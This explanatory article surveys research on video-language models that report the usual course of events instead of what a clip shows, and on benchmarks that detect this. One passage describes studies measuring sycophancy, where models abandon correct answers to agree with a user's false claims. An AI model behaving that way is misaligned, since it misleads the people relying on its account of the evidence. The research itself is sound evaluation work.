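# When video question answering models report what usually happens instead of what the clip shows

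## What does it mean to answer from expectation instead of from the clip?

A video-language model takes video frames and text, usually a question, and answers in text. *Caved or Convinced* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists incident review, surveillance, procedure checking and content moderation among the uses of such models. In all four, the person asking wants to know what happened in one recording. During training, the models also learn how events usually go. For example, cooks cut food before they serve it, and candles melt and do not grow back. This background knowledge matches most footage, but when a clip shows something different, a model may still describe what usually happens.

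In *What Happens When*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a campfire video in which someone arranges stones in a circle around pine needles, lights the needles, and then looks at the ashes. The prompt listed these three steps under the letters A, B and C and asked for the order in which the video shows them. GPT-4o answered correctly. The researchers then swapped the first and last segments, so that the clip opened on the ashes and ended with the stones and unburnt needles. GPT-4o gave the same order as before, which was now wrong. The researchers also measured this pattern across two collections of instructional videos.

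An *event prior* is what a model has learned about which events usually occur, in what order and with what timing. The *usual order* is the normal sequence of steps in an activity, such as cut, cook, serve. A model shows *expectation bias* when it gives the answer its event prior suggests even though the clip shows something else. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) calls this "temporal expectation bias" and illustrates it with a candle video played backwards, in which the candle rebuilds itself but the model describes ordinary melting.

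### From video to answer

Before the model interprets a video, sampling discards most of it. According to Google's documentation, Gemini models sample one frame per second by default, so they receive 60 of the 1,800 frames in a one-minute clip filmed at 30 frames per second. Google warns that fast action may lose detail. Other set-ups fix the number of frames instead of the rate. Sethuraman and colleagues gave 75 frames to GPT-5-nano and 64 to the open-weight models they tested. Four recent Gemini versions (3.8 Flash, 3.7 Flash, 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash Lite) also offer a mode in which the model requests stretches of the video and adjusts the frame rate to suit the question. In that mode, expectation could in principle influence which frames the model loads as well as how it interprets them.

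A vision encoder, a neural network for images, then turns the sampled frames into lists of numbers that describe small patches of the picture. A projector converts these lists into *tokens*, the units a language model also uses for words. In the widely used family of open models described in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the projector is a two-layer network, called a merger, that compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one token. The number of tokens per frame varies. Gemini uses 258 for a frame at its higher resolution and 66 at its low one, so the 60 frames of a one-minute clip take up about 15,500 or 4,000 tokens, respectively.

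The language model receives one long sequence. In the layout that *Causality Matters* (Shi, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes, an instruction comes first, then the visual tokens, then the user's question. Each token has a *position index*, a number that marks its place in the sequence, and *ViKey* (2026) notes that these indices reflect the order of the frames. The sequence also conveys order because each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so a late frame can take up information from an early one but not the reverse. *Causality Matters* argues that this restriction matters more than the indices do.

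Position indices do not measure clock time. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that samples between 1 and 16 frames per second depending on how much moves in the picture, so one step in the index can mean a full second or a sixteenth of one. MOSS-VL therefore places a written timestamp before each frame, and Qwen3-VL places one before each small group of frames.

In the swapped campfire clip, the ashes appear early and the unburnt needles late. Any indices or timestamps also follow the altered video. So the input contains the new order if the sampled frames cover the steps, and nothing in it marks the clip as altered.

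The language model then calculates a probability for every possible next token, the system picks one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Those probabilities depend on the whole input sequence and on the model's trained parameters. The event prior is not stored separately within those parameters, and part of it may not come from video. Qwen3-VL, for example, starts from a language model trained on text, and its first full round of multimodal training includes only a small amount of video.

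A multiple-choice question offers fixed options, so it is simple to grade and the score from blind guessing is known (50% with two options, 25% with four). Ordering tasks, like the campfire case, work similarly, and a random ordering of three steps is right one time in six. A free-text question asks the model to describe the clip in its own words, and a person or program must then judge the description. Sethuraman and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to grade whether descriptions of altered clips mentioned the alteration, and they counted partial mentions as correct. The event prior probably affects multiple-choice and free-text answers differently. A multiple-choice question includes the unexpected answer among its options, whereas in free text the model has to produce an unlikely account word by word, and a description that begins with a melting candle is likely to continue that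 way.

### When expectation is the better guide

People constantly rely on an event prior, so having one is not a defect. In an example from Ahn and colleagues, someone enters a kitchen and reaches for ingredients, and any viewer expects cooking to follow. More generally, *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) explains that an image alone often fits several different states of the world, and prior knowledge is needed to tell which is likely.

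Bayes' rule shows how much the prior should count. In an invented example, 5% of the clips in a collection run backwards, so the prior odds of "backwards", before anyone looks at a clip, are 1 to 19. If frames like those in the clip turn up four times as often in backward clips as in forward ones, we multiply the prior odds by four to get 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%. "Forwards" is still the better answer, even though the frames are evidence for "backwards". If such frames turn up 100 times as often in backward clips, the odds become 100 to 19 and the probability about 84%, so a model that still answers "forwards" is making an error.

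The rule can also show what happens when a model gives the evidence too little weight. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, write it as a sum of logarithms and add a weight for each source of evidence. With a single source, the formula is:

log(odds after the evidence) = log(prior odds) + weight × log(strength of the evidence)

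A weight of 1 gives the standard Bayes' rule, and a weight of one half reduces 100-to-1 evidence to 10-to-1. Barua and colleagues used their version for text passages that contradict still images, so it is only a way of thinking about the order of events in video.

| Frames favour "backwards" | Probability of "backwards" | Same, with the evidence at half weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (no evidence) | 5% | 5% |
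| 4 to 1 | 17% | 10% |
| 19 to 1 | 50% | 19% |
| 100 to 1 | 84% | 34% |

If one clip in twenty really runs backwards, a model that gives the frames half their proper weight would rate the two answers equally likely only when the frames favoured "backwards" by 361 to 1. An exaggerated prior has a similar effect. If the model behaves as though only one clip in a thousand runs backwards, evidence of 100 to 1 raises the probability to only about 9%. These two faults are hard to tell apart from the answers to a single set of clips.

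Relying on the prior is tempting because it works well on average. If a visual cue pointed the right way in 80% of clips, it would provide 4-to-1 evidence, and a model that always followed it would be right 80% of the time. A model that ignored the video and always answered "forwards" would be right 95% of the time in this collection, but wrong about every backward clip. For someone reviewing an incident or checking a procedure, the unusual clips may be the whole reason for asking.

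Tests built from altered clips can penalize a sensible model when the clips are unclear. Suppose half the clips in a test run backwards, but the model expects only 5% to. That prior is wrong for the test, though it may be right for the footage the model will meet elsewhere, and with weak evidence the model would fail many items. This is much less of a problem when the clips are clear, because strong evidence should overcome any reasonable prior. Test designers therefore need some check on clarity, and Sethuraman and colleagues had people attempt the same kinds of task as the models.

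But a clip that is clear to a person watching all of it may be unclear in the frames the model receives. Cao and colleagues measure this with a *coverage ratio*, the length of an event divided by the time between sampled frames. When the ratio is below 1, an evenly spaced sample can miss the event altogether. A three-second step in a ten-minute video, sampled at 64 frames, has a coverage ratio of 0.32, so a sample with a random starting point would catch it about one time in three. The model needs a frame from each of two steps to see which came first. If the sample misses one of them, the model has only its prior to go on (the first row of the table), and a wrong answer is then due to the sampling.

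### Four errors that look the same

Even when the sample includes every step, a model can give the usual order for reasons other than expectation bias. The campfire clip is useful for comparing these reasons because each could have led to the same wrong answer.

A model may fail to register the order of events even when the frames show it. Sethuraman and colleagues distinguish an *encoding failure*, in which the relevant signal never enters the model's internal representation of the video, from a *prior override*, in which the signal enters but what the model has learned overrides it. Strictly speaking, only the override is expectation bias, because after an encoding failure the prior merely fills a gap. GPT-4o's two campfire answers don't show which happened, and its correct answer on the original clip doesn't help because the prior alone would have produced it. The difference matters in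 practice because a correction late in the process might recover a suppressed signal but cannot restore one that was never there. Finding out which has happened generally requires measuring what goes on inside the model.

A model can answer from a single frame and ignore the order of events. For example, a picture of ashes in a ring of stones is enough to suggest the whole story of a campfire. This differs from following the event prior, and some questions can reveal the difference. If asked what the swapped clip shows last, a model that relied on the final frame would correctly name the stones and unburnt needles, while one that followed the usual order would name the ashes. *EgoIntent* (2026), a benchmark that covers what a person is doing, why, and what comes next, checks this more systematically by comparing four inputs: the frames in order, the same frames shuffled, the last frame alone,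 and only the name of the scene. If a model scores as well with the last frame as with the full clip, its score is not evidence that it followed the sequence.

A model can answer from the wording of the question without using the video. Ahn and colleagues removed phrases such as "then" and "that man" from their captions because a reader could use them to order the steps without any video. Yet in the published campfire example, captions A, B and C are already listed in the usual order, so a model that copied the list would have given the same answer as GPT-4o. Changing the order of the list would test for that. For a harsher check on cooking videos, Sethuraman and colleagues keep the question but replace every frame with a black image. A model that still answers "cut, cook, serve" is working from the text. This is not clearly separate from expectation bias, because a list of familiar steps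 can trigger the event prior by itself.

Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with a user's false claims *sycophancy*. *Flattery in Motion* (Zhou, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) measures it in video models, mostly with two turns. The model first answers a neutral question about the clip, and the user then expresses doubt or asserts something false. The score is the share of initially correct answers that the model changes to incorrect ones. Sycophancy looks like expectation bias when the user claims that events happened in their usual order, so a claim that goes against that order is more informative. For example, if a user watches the original campfire clip and insists that the ashes came first, a model that defers to users will tend to agree, while one that answers from expectation will tend to disagree. Sycophancy can't explain GPT-4o's answer in the campfire case, because the prompt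 asked only for the order of the steps and made no claim about it.

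## Why can a high score hide the problem, and what kind of test exposes it?

Researchers usually compare video-language models by their accuracy on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of videos and questions with known answers. Most of these videos show ordinary events, such as candles burning down or cooks chopping food before frying it. In such videos, the *expected answer*, the one that would be right if events took their usual course, is nearly always correct. A model therefore gets the same credit whether its answer is based on the clip or on what usually happens.

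In the invented collection from the previous section, where 5% of the clips run backwards, a model that always answers "forwards" scores 95%. A model that bases its answers on the video but misreads 5% of clips in each direction also scores 95%. If the collection held only forward clips, the model that ignores the video would score 100%, while the one that uses it would still score 95%.

### What happens to the scores when videos run backwards

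An obvious check is to disturb the order of the frames and see whether the score drops. Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025), in *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, did this with eight well-known benchmarks. They showed models each video forwards, in reverse and with its frames shuffled, and kept grading against the original answer. A weak model could make a good benchmark look insensitive, so they first compared eight open models on one benchmark, TVBench. They kept three that were accurate and reacted clearly to reversal: LLaVA-OneVision-7B, LLaVA-Video-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. (The "7B" stands for about 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.)

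The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B alongside a divergence score, explained below. Vinoground appears twice because it has two tasks: choosing the right caption for a video and choosing the right video for a caption.

| Benchmark | Forwards | Shuffled | Reversed | Divergence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITATECS | 83.0% | 81.5% | 81.3% | 0.039 |
| TemporalBench (short videos) | 68.4% | 67.2% | 66.2% | 0.062 |
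| NExT-QA | 81.5% | 79.8% | 79.8% | 0.073 |
| PerceptionTest | 68.8% | 65.9% | 64.9% | 0.083 |
| VideoMME (short videos) | 72.3% | 69.6% | 71.0% | 0.113 |
| Vinoground (choose the video) | 56.0% | 48.6% | 53.4% | 0.212 |
| Vinoground (choose the caption) | 61.1% | 49.5% | 38.7% | 0.408 |
| TempCompass | 73.9% | 65.2% | 57.2% | 0.461 |
| TVBench | 54.7% | 42.3% | 33.7% | 0.549 |

Reversing the videos lowered scores by at most 2.3 percentage points on VITATECS for any of the three models, and by only 2 to 4 points on TemporalBench. Scores fell by about 17 points on TempCompass, 15 to 21 on TVBench, and 22 to 32 on Vinoground's caption task.

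A large drop in score when videos are reversed is a good sign for both the benchmark and the model. If reversal turns an opening door into a closing one, a model that follows the clip will answer "closing" and be marked wrong. This is probably why reversal lowers scores more than shuffling does on TempCompass and TVBench. On Vinoground's caption task, guessing gives 50%, and all three models scored below 40% on reversed videos, so they must have followed the reversed content at least some of the time.

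Accuracy only registers answers that switch. Xue and colleagues therefore also define a *temporal divergence score*, which compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options. If p is the probability of an option given the forward clip, and r its probability given the reversed clip, the score for one question is:

divergence score = sum over all options of p × log(p / r)

This score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Suppose a model shown the forward clip gives "opening" 90% and "closing" 10%. If it gives the same probabilities for the reversed clip, the score is 0. If they shift to 60% and 40%, the score is 0.23 (with natural logarithms), even though the model's answer is still "opening". If they swap completely, the score is 1.76. The researchers dropped questions that the models answered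 better in reverse, and used the score to pick questions for their own test, AoTBench.

A low score can mean either that the question doesn't need the order or that the model doesn't use it. This matters a good deal for expectation bias, because a model that always assumed the usual course of events would assign the same probabilities in both directions and score 0 even on a question that depends entirely on order. Choosing responsive models reduces this problem, but using three 7B models from 2024 and 2025 can't eliminate it.

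*Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger and more recent audit, points the same way. It sampled up to 300 questions from each of 115 multiple-choice benchmarks. On the 51 benchmarks where it tested Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B with shuffled frames, a model kept a median of 96% of its accuracy. This figure slightly understates the effect of shuffling, because accuracy includes lucky guesses, which are just as likely when the frames are out of order. On a four-option benchmark, a score of 60% would fall to 57.6%, which is still a small loss, at about 7% of the model's gain over the 25% expected from guessing. On 6 of 15 benchmarks that their creators present as tests of temporal reasoning, accuracy stayed above 90% of the full-video level.

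On 35 of the 115 benchmarks, methods that never saw a frame came within five points of Gemini 3.5 Flash with 32 frames. Some of these benchmarks are so hard that Gemini barely beat guessing even with the video. But the share of benchmarks with such a small gap rose from 19% among those released up to 2024 to 34% among those from 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues suspect that language models, which now help write many of the questions, leave clues in the text.

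### Which questions need the order of the frames?

An average over a whole benchmark mixes questions that depend on order with questions that do not. In *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, Rahman (2026) separates them by giving a model progressively more of each video. At first the frames are blank, so the model has only the question, the options and the timestamps. Next it sees the opening frame, repeated, and finally the full video. The *multi-frame gain* is accuracy on the full video minus accuracy on the repeated opening frame. Rahman also measures the *order-gain*, which is accuracy on the full video minus accuracy on the same frames shuffled.

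The next table gives both gains, in percentage points, for the 1,580 TempCompass questions, which cover 410 short videos. The figures are averages over five open models, three sizes of Molmo2 and two of Qwen3-VL.

| Question about | Multi-frame gain, Molmo2 | Multi-frame gain, Qwen3-VL | Order-gain, Molmo2 | Order-gain, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of an attribute | 46 | 52 | 37 | 37 |
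| Order of events | 29 | 21 | 33 | 30 |
| Direction of movement | 17 | 19 | 14 | 12 |
| Speed | 11 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Action | 9 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| All questions | 22 | 21 | 17 | 15 |

A typical attribute question asks whether a background turns from pink to blue or from blue to pink. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 33% of attribute questions correctly with blank frames, 29% with one frame, 43% with shuffled frames and 83% with the intact video. On action questions, the same model scored 57% with blank frames, 92% with one frame, 96% with shuffled frames and 98% with the intact video. Across the models, about half the action questions can be answered correctly without any picture, compared with 29% by guessing. A high score on action questions is therefore almost no evidence that a model follows a sequence.

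Speed questions show why one check is not enough. A model needs several frames to answer them, but the order of the frames hardly matters, perhaps because shuffled frames still reveal how far an object has moved. A researcher who looked only at the gain from using several frames instead of one would wrongly take it as evidence that the model follows the sequence.

The gains also depend on which single frame the model is given. In questions about the order of events, the opening frame shows what came first, which raises the single-frame score. This explains how the order-gain can exceed the multi-frame gain. Rahman checked this on TVBench with a frame from the middle of the video. On questions that Molmo2-4B had answered correctly from the full video but not from the opening frame, its accuracy was 18% with the middle frame, 41% with two frames, 60% with four and 80% with eight. On the remaining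 questions, using more than two frames made no difference. So the multi-frame gain seems to come from combining frames rather than from an unlucky choice of single frame.

### Why indifference to shuffling is not proof of expectation bias

Ahn and colleagues also found that models do well on existing benchmarks when the frames are shuffled, and they suspected that the models were relying on knowledge of typical scenarios. That may be right, but the scores would also stay high if the questions didn't depend on frame order, like Rahman's action questions, or if the models were answering from a single frame or from the wording.

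Shuffling may also leave some of the order intact. Many models receive a written timestamp with each frame, and Rahman's main test kept the timestamps in place while moving the frames. When each timestamp moved with its frame instead, Qwen3-VL-8B recovered about 7 of the 16 points it had lost to shuffling. A model that read such timestamps perfectly could reconstruct the whole sequence, so shuffling would not lower its score even though it was tracking order.

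A more basic problem is that a shuffled video shows a jumble rather than a different course of events, and the researcher still grades the model against what happened in the original. In ordinary footage, what happened is also what the model would expect, so it can answer from expectation and be marked correct. A test for expectation bias needs a clip that shows something coherent that contradicts the expectation.

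A large order-gain shows that a model uses the order of the frames on some questions, but the model might still report the usual sequence of events when the frames show a different one, as most of Rahman's models often did on reversed clips.

### What a valid test needs

The swapped campfire clip is a useful starting point for a better test because the correct order has changed and anyone can say what the new order is. This isn't true of every question. Reversing a clip changes the answer to "Is the door opening or closing?" but not to "What colour is the door?", and for some questions nobody can say in advance what the new answer should be. Rahman used questions whose answers flip predictably, such as a change of scene "from A to B", and excluded those where the new answer was not among the options. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via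 Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning*, had people inspect every pair of videos in their DyBench test and discarded a pair if the answer to either video was ambiguous or if the edit had changed any other relevant cue.

The options must include the expected answer, or the test can't detect the bias, and should include at least one other wrong answer. If the only options are "opening" and "closing", every mistake on a reversed clip is the expected answer, even if the model is guessing. With a third, unrelated option, random mistakes would be the expected answer about half the time, so a much larger share would point to the event prior. The three campfire steps can be put in six orders, five of them wrong, so random mistakes would produce the usual order only one time in five.

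A model that can't recognize burnt ashes will get the order wrong whether or not it relies on what usually happens. The test should therefore check that the model can recognize each event on its own. For their VECTOR benchmark, Ahn and colleagues chose 20 kinds of action that models already recognized well in single clips. They also score which events a model lists, regardless of order, so that a missed event isn't mistaken for an ordering error.

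The test also needs an ordering task with no usual order, which VECTOR provides. It joins unrelated clips, such as swimming and eating spaghetti, so knowing what usually happens neither helps nor hinders. GPT-4o put four such events in exactly the right order 80% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 78%. With eight events, they scored 52% and 59%. A model that succeeds here but fails on the swapped campfire is probably misled by expectation, not generally bad at ordering events. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, got only 23% of the four-event sequences right, so a wrong answer about the campfire would be much weaker evidence that expectation misled it. The comparison is imperfect because VECTOR's abrupt cuts mark where each event begins more clearly than natural footage does.

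People scored 85% on the same VECTOR tasks with four events and 80% with eight. GPT-4o's 80% with four events is close to the human score, but its 52% with eight is 28 points lower. Human results also show that the clips are clear enough for people to answer the questions. Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Not Another Text Benchmark*) think human results should be used only to show this. They tested ten people on a subset of their questions but declined to rank them against models, partly because people remember earlier clips while a model starts afresh with each query.

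A test also needs a chance rate, which can be calculated in more than one way. *SAW-Bench* (2026) reports both the score from random answers and the score from always giving the most frequent answer. The difference matters for event order. If 70% of the clips in a test run forwards, a model that always answers "forwards" scores 70%, not 50%. A text-only run is a stricter baseline. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026), an audit of questions about traffic videos, defines the *blind gap* as text-only accuracy minus chance, and the *visual gain* as the accuracy added by the video. In an extreme case, *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026) found that four leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-VL-235B, correctly answered 82% to 85% of its 2,023 questions without any frames. Adding frames changed their scores by between −1.8 and +0.3 points.

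Finally, the edit itself may give the answer away or make the clip hard to understand. In *CounterVid* (2026), which used generated videos as altered clips, ten people reviewed each of 300 examples. They rated 66.6% of the videos good or excellent and 12% below acceptable. A test can keep the edit from giving the answer away by putting the same kind of edit into both versions. In DyBench's questions about event order, both videos join the same two segments in opposite orders, so the cut doesn't show which video is which. When Chakraborty and colleagues remove an event from a clip, they also make versions with scrambled segments or unrelated footage to check whether the editing alone changes the answers.

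Using two natural videos avoids editing, but the videos may differ in other ways. For *Plan-and-Verify Video Reward Reasoning with Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph Grounding* (2026), three annotators reviewed all 500 of Vinoground's pairs and removed those that showed different people or clearly different backgrounds. In such pairs, a single frame could be enough to tell the videos apart.

Even a clean reversal can change how hard a question is as well as its answer. On TVBench's questions about moving objects, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 38% on the forward clips and 79% on the reversed ones. In many of the forward clips the movement comes early, and Rahman found signs that this model judges direction mainly from the late frames. Reversal moved the action into those late frames, which made the questions easier for the model.

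### Why pairs are harder to fool

A *counterfactual video* meets many of these requirements. It is a clip altered so that the correct answer changes in a known way while most of the content stays the same. The model answers the same question about the original and the altered clip, and *pair accuracy* is the share of pairs for which it answers both correctly.

The table works this through for questions with two options, where the two members of each pair have opposite answers.

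| What the model does | Accuracy on single clips | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the expected answer | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 25% |
| Follows the clip in half the pairs, gives the expected answer in the rest | 75% | 50% |
| Is right 75% of the time, with independent errors | 75% | 56% |
| Is right 90% of the time, with independent errors | 90% | 81% |

A model that always gives the same answer gets one member of each pair right, so its score on single clips matches guessing, but it never gets both members of a pair right. In practice, Qwen3-VL-8B without any video answered 28% of DyBench's single questions correctly but only 0.4% of the pairs. Random answers would get 13% of the pairs right, since some questions have three or four options.

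Pair accuracy does not show which answer a model keeps giving. A model that always chose option A, or always said "closing", would also score zero if the options stayed in the same order. A model that partly relies on expectation can also have nearly the same pair accuracy as one that makes scattered mistakes, as in the two rows at 75%. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to check whether the errors occur mainly on the altered clips and whether the wrong answer is usually the expected one.

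### How models score on the paired tests

Several benchmarks built on these ideas before the current generation of models. TempCompass (2024) includes videos with the same static content but conflicting events over time, some made by reversing a clip. TVBench (2024) contains questions that models are not meant to be able to answer from a single frame or from shuffled frames. Each Vinoground (2024) example has two natural videos and two captions, and the strictest score requires a model to match all of them correctly. Minimal Video Pairs (2025) uses two nearly identical videos with the same question but opposite answers, mostly to test physical understanding.

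Older results were poor. Xue and colleagues list strict Vinoground scores of 24.6% for GPT-4o and 10.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, where guessing gives 16.7%. On TVBench, where guessing gives about one third, GPT-4o scored 55%. Newer open models have made uneven progress on TVBench. Rahman measured 66% for Molmo2-4B and 65% for Molmo2-8B, but only 57% and 56% for the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL. With shuffled frames, all four dropped to between 37% and 40%, so most of their gain over guessing depends on frame order. Some researchers, including Du and colleagues, now use TVBench for training, and a model trained on it can't be tested on it fairly.

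Du and colleagues directly compare more recent proprietary models, using 32 frames per video. Their comparison includes TimeBlind, a 2026 benchmark of closely matched videos with both an ordinary accuracy score and a strict paired score.

| Model | TempCompass, single questions | TimeBlind, single questions | TimeBlind, strict paired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.4% | 67.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.5% | 77.2% | 45.5% |
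| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.1% | 67.8% | 27.8% |

On TempCompass the three models are within two points of each other, and Gemini 3.1 Pro comes last. GPT-4o had already scored 74.8% on it, according to Xue and colleagues, so the benchmark barely reflects two years of progress. On TimeBlind's strict score, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads the other two by about 18 points but still fails more than half the time. Part of that drop occurs because any strict score magnifies ordinary mistakes. TimeBlind also covers more kinds of temporal change than the order of events. None of the three is still its developer's strongest model, so the figures are better evidence of how much the choice of score matters than of what the best current models can do.

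## What do models answer when familiar steps appear in an unfamiliar order?

GPT-4o's wrong answer about the swapped campfire clip comes from a larger experiment. Ahn and colleagues drew 534 test items from MECD, a collection of captioned videos, and 296 from a similar collection called HiREST. Each video has three to six events, with one caption per event. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024, had to put the captions in the order the video showed, first for the original video and then for a version with the event segments shuffled. An answer counted as correct only if the whole order was right.

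| Model | Collection | Original order | Shuffled | Biased ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | MECD | 40.8% | 2.1% | 80.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MECD | 37.6% | 1.8% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | MECD | 32.6% | 2.6% | 93.2% |
| GPT-4o | HiREST | 35.8% | 1.7% | 83.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | HiREST | 26.7% | 2.7% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | HiREST | 25.3% | 2.7% | 90.7% |

A score near 2% is roughly what a model would get if it ignored the order of the segments. Suppose every video had four events and a model gave the same answer for a video whatever order its segments were in. If that answer was right for 41% of the original videos, it would be wrong for the shuffled versions of those videos. For the other 59%, it would match the shuffled order only by chance, about one time in 23, which comes to 2.6% of all videos. With three events per video the figure would be 12%, and with five it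 would be 0.5%.

### What the biased ratio counts

A low score does not show which wrong order a model gave. Ahn and colleagues therefore define the *biased ratio* in the last column of the table. It covers only the videos that a model got right in the original order and wrong when shuffled:

biased ratio = videos in this group with the same answer both times / all videos in this group

Out of every 100 MECD videos, GPT-4o ordered about 41 correctly in the original version and 2 in the shuffled version. If those 2 were also among the 41, then 39 videos went from right to wrong. If GPT-4o gave the same answer both times for 31 of those 39, it repeated the original order in about 80% of them. Random mistakes would repeat it only about 4% of the time with four events, which have 23 possible wrong orders, and 20% of the time with three.

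The 80% ratio leaves out the 59 videos in every 100 that GPT-4o got wrong even in the original order, so it does not mean that GPT-4o answered from expectation 80% of the time. On some of those 59, it may have reported a usual order that the original video didn't follow, and on others it may have misread the footage. As a share of all videos, the repeated answers make up roughly 31 in 100 for GPT-4o on MECD, and between about 19 and 33 in 100 across the three models and two collections. The ratio also overrepresents videos in which the event prior and the clip agree, because a model that relies on its prior gets exactly those right in the original version.

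Some of the repeated answers could come from copying the captions in the order listed, if the other prompts list them in the usual order as the campfire prompt does. GPT-4o can't always have done this, because it would then have scored 100% on the original videos, but copying could explain part of the 80%.

### Can the models put events in order at all?

GPT-4o's score on VECTOR's unrelated clips fell from 80% to 52% as the number of events rose from four to eight. Expectation can't explain this drop, because those clips have no usual order. When Ahn and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,400 separate clips of single events, the models named the action correctly in over 90% of them on average, so most of the difficulty lay in keeping track of the sequence.

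Two more lenient scores support this. When order did not count, GPT-4o listed 94.5% of the events in four-event videos and 92.4% in eight-event videos. It put 93% and 87% of the events in the right position. This fairly small drop per position became a large drop in exact orders because one misplaced event makes the whole answer wrong. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an open model, named 80% of the events in eight-event videos but got the full order right in only 0.3% of them. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro got much worse as the number of events rose from 8 to 16, while people did not. Extra frames stopped helping beyond a certain point.

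Perception and memory therefore explain some of the errors on instructional videos too, but they probably don't explain a score as low as 2%, since those videos have at most six events. Still, 80% is too high a standard for them, because two steps of a recipe may share a kitchen, a cook and a pan, whereas swimming and eating spaghetti look nothing alike. GPT-4o scored only 41% on the original MECD videos, even with help from its event prior, so the steps were probably hard to tell apart.

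VECTOR also includes a task in which the clip itself sets up an expectation. Two activities alternate, an unrelated one interrupts the pattern, and the model must say at which of seven positions the interruption comes. GPT-4o got 19% right and Gemini 1.5 Pro 18%. Guessing would give 14%, and people scored 80%. GPT-4o has trouble counting clips even when there is no pattern, since it found the position of a single named event among eight only 46% of the time. The low scores therefore don't necessarily mean that the models expected the pattern to continue.

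### Reordered cooking videos

Sethuraman and colleagues tested somewhat newer models on cooking videos as part of REVEAL, a benchmark with five probes. Two of the probes check whether a model takes in visual information at all. One asks which way the camera moves, and the other spreads the contents of each frame over several frames. The remaining three set the video against a false claim by the user, against the wording of the question, or against the event prior. (The last of these uses reversed clips, missing events and inserted anomalies.)

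The 12 models are Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-VL-235B, three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, four versions of Qwen2-VL, and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B. Five computer science and electrical engineering students did the same kinds of task, which gives a human score for each probe.

The probe on wording, which tested six of the models, includes the reordered videos. Sethuraman and colleagues rearranged the steps of videos from YouCook2, a collection of recipes with marked steps, and asked for the first action, the last action or the full order. In one of their examples, the original video shows someone cutting vegetables, boiling water, adding seasoning and then serving. The altered clip starts with serving and ends with boiling water, so the last action is "boil water", but a model that relies on the usual order would answer "serve". Each question has four options: the correct answer, the answer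 that fits the usual order and two others.

The researchers also ran their black-image check and a version with unrelated videos. In both, the correct choice was an option stating that the video doesn't provide the answer.

| | Reordered | Black video | Unrelated video | Errors that match the expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.9% | 100% | 96.1% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1% | 9.3% | 72.4% | 68.1% |
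| GPT-5-nano | 24.5% | 56.8% | 27.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.4% | 15.6% | 23.0% | 64.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 17.2% | 18.1% | 20.5% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 16.0% | 14.9% | 19.2% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 13.6% | 14.2% | 17.1% | 66.8% |

Random guessing would score 25%. On the reordered videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored far higher than that, but still 26 points below people. The other five models scored below 25%. GPT-5-nano's shortfall is too small to matter, but scores of 14% or 16% are hard to explain by poor visual perception alone, because guessing without the video would do better. Something must have drawn these models towards a particular wrong answer. Larger size didn't help either, as Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored slightly lower than the 7B version.

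When the models were wrong, they usually chose the answer that would have been right for the original recipe. The last column of the table gives the share of each model's errors that fit this pattern, which Sethuraman and colleagues call the *Cumulative Language Prior*. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give a share of one in three, but the models' shares ranged from 56% to 70%.

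This measure pools the reordered, black and unrelated videos, so it doesn't isolate the effect of an unusual order. The problem is greatest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because black videos would account for about 61% of its errors if the three conditions contributed equal numbers of questions. Its figure for ten-second black videos is 70.9%, which leaves about 64% for the reordered and unrelated videos combined. The same calculation gives about 51% for GPT-5-nano and 69% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. These rough estimates are all well above one third, but they still combine reordered and unrelated videos.

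Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely identified the black videos as lacking evidence, yet it was the best model by a wide margin on real videos. GPT-5-nano showed the opposite pattern. So a model can be poor at recognizing missing evidence and still follow the evidence fairly well when there is some.

### A usual order learned without language

The wording of a question can trigger the event prior, but the language model may not be the only source of the problem. Kim, Zhang and Jung (2025), in *Exploring Ordinal Bias in Action Recognition for Instructional Videos*, found a similar tendency in five action-segmentation models that contain no language model. These models take features extracted from a video and label each frame with an action from a fixed list. They use the term *ordinal bias* for relying on which actions usually follow one another in the training data.

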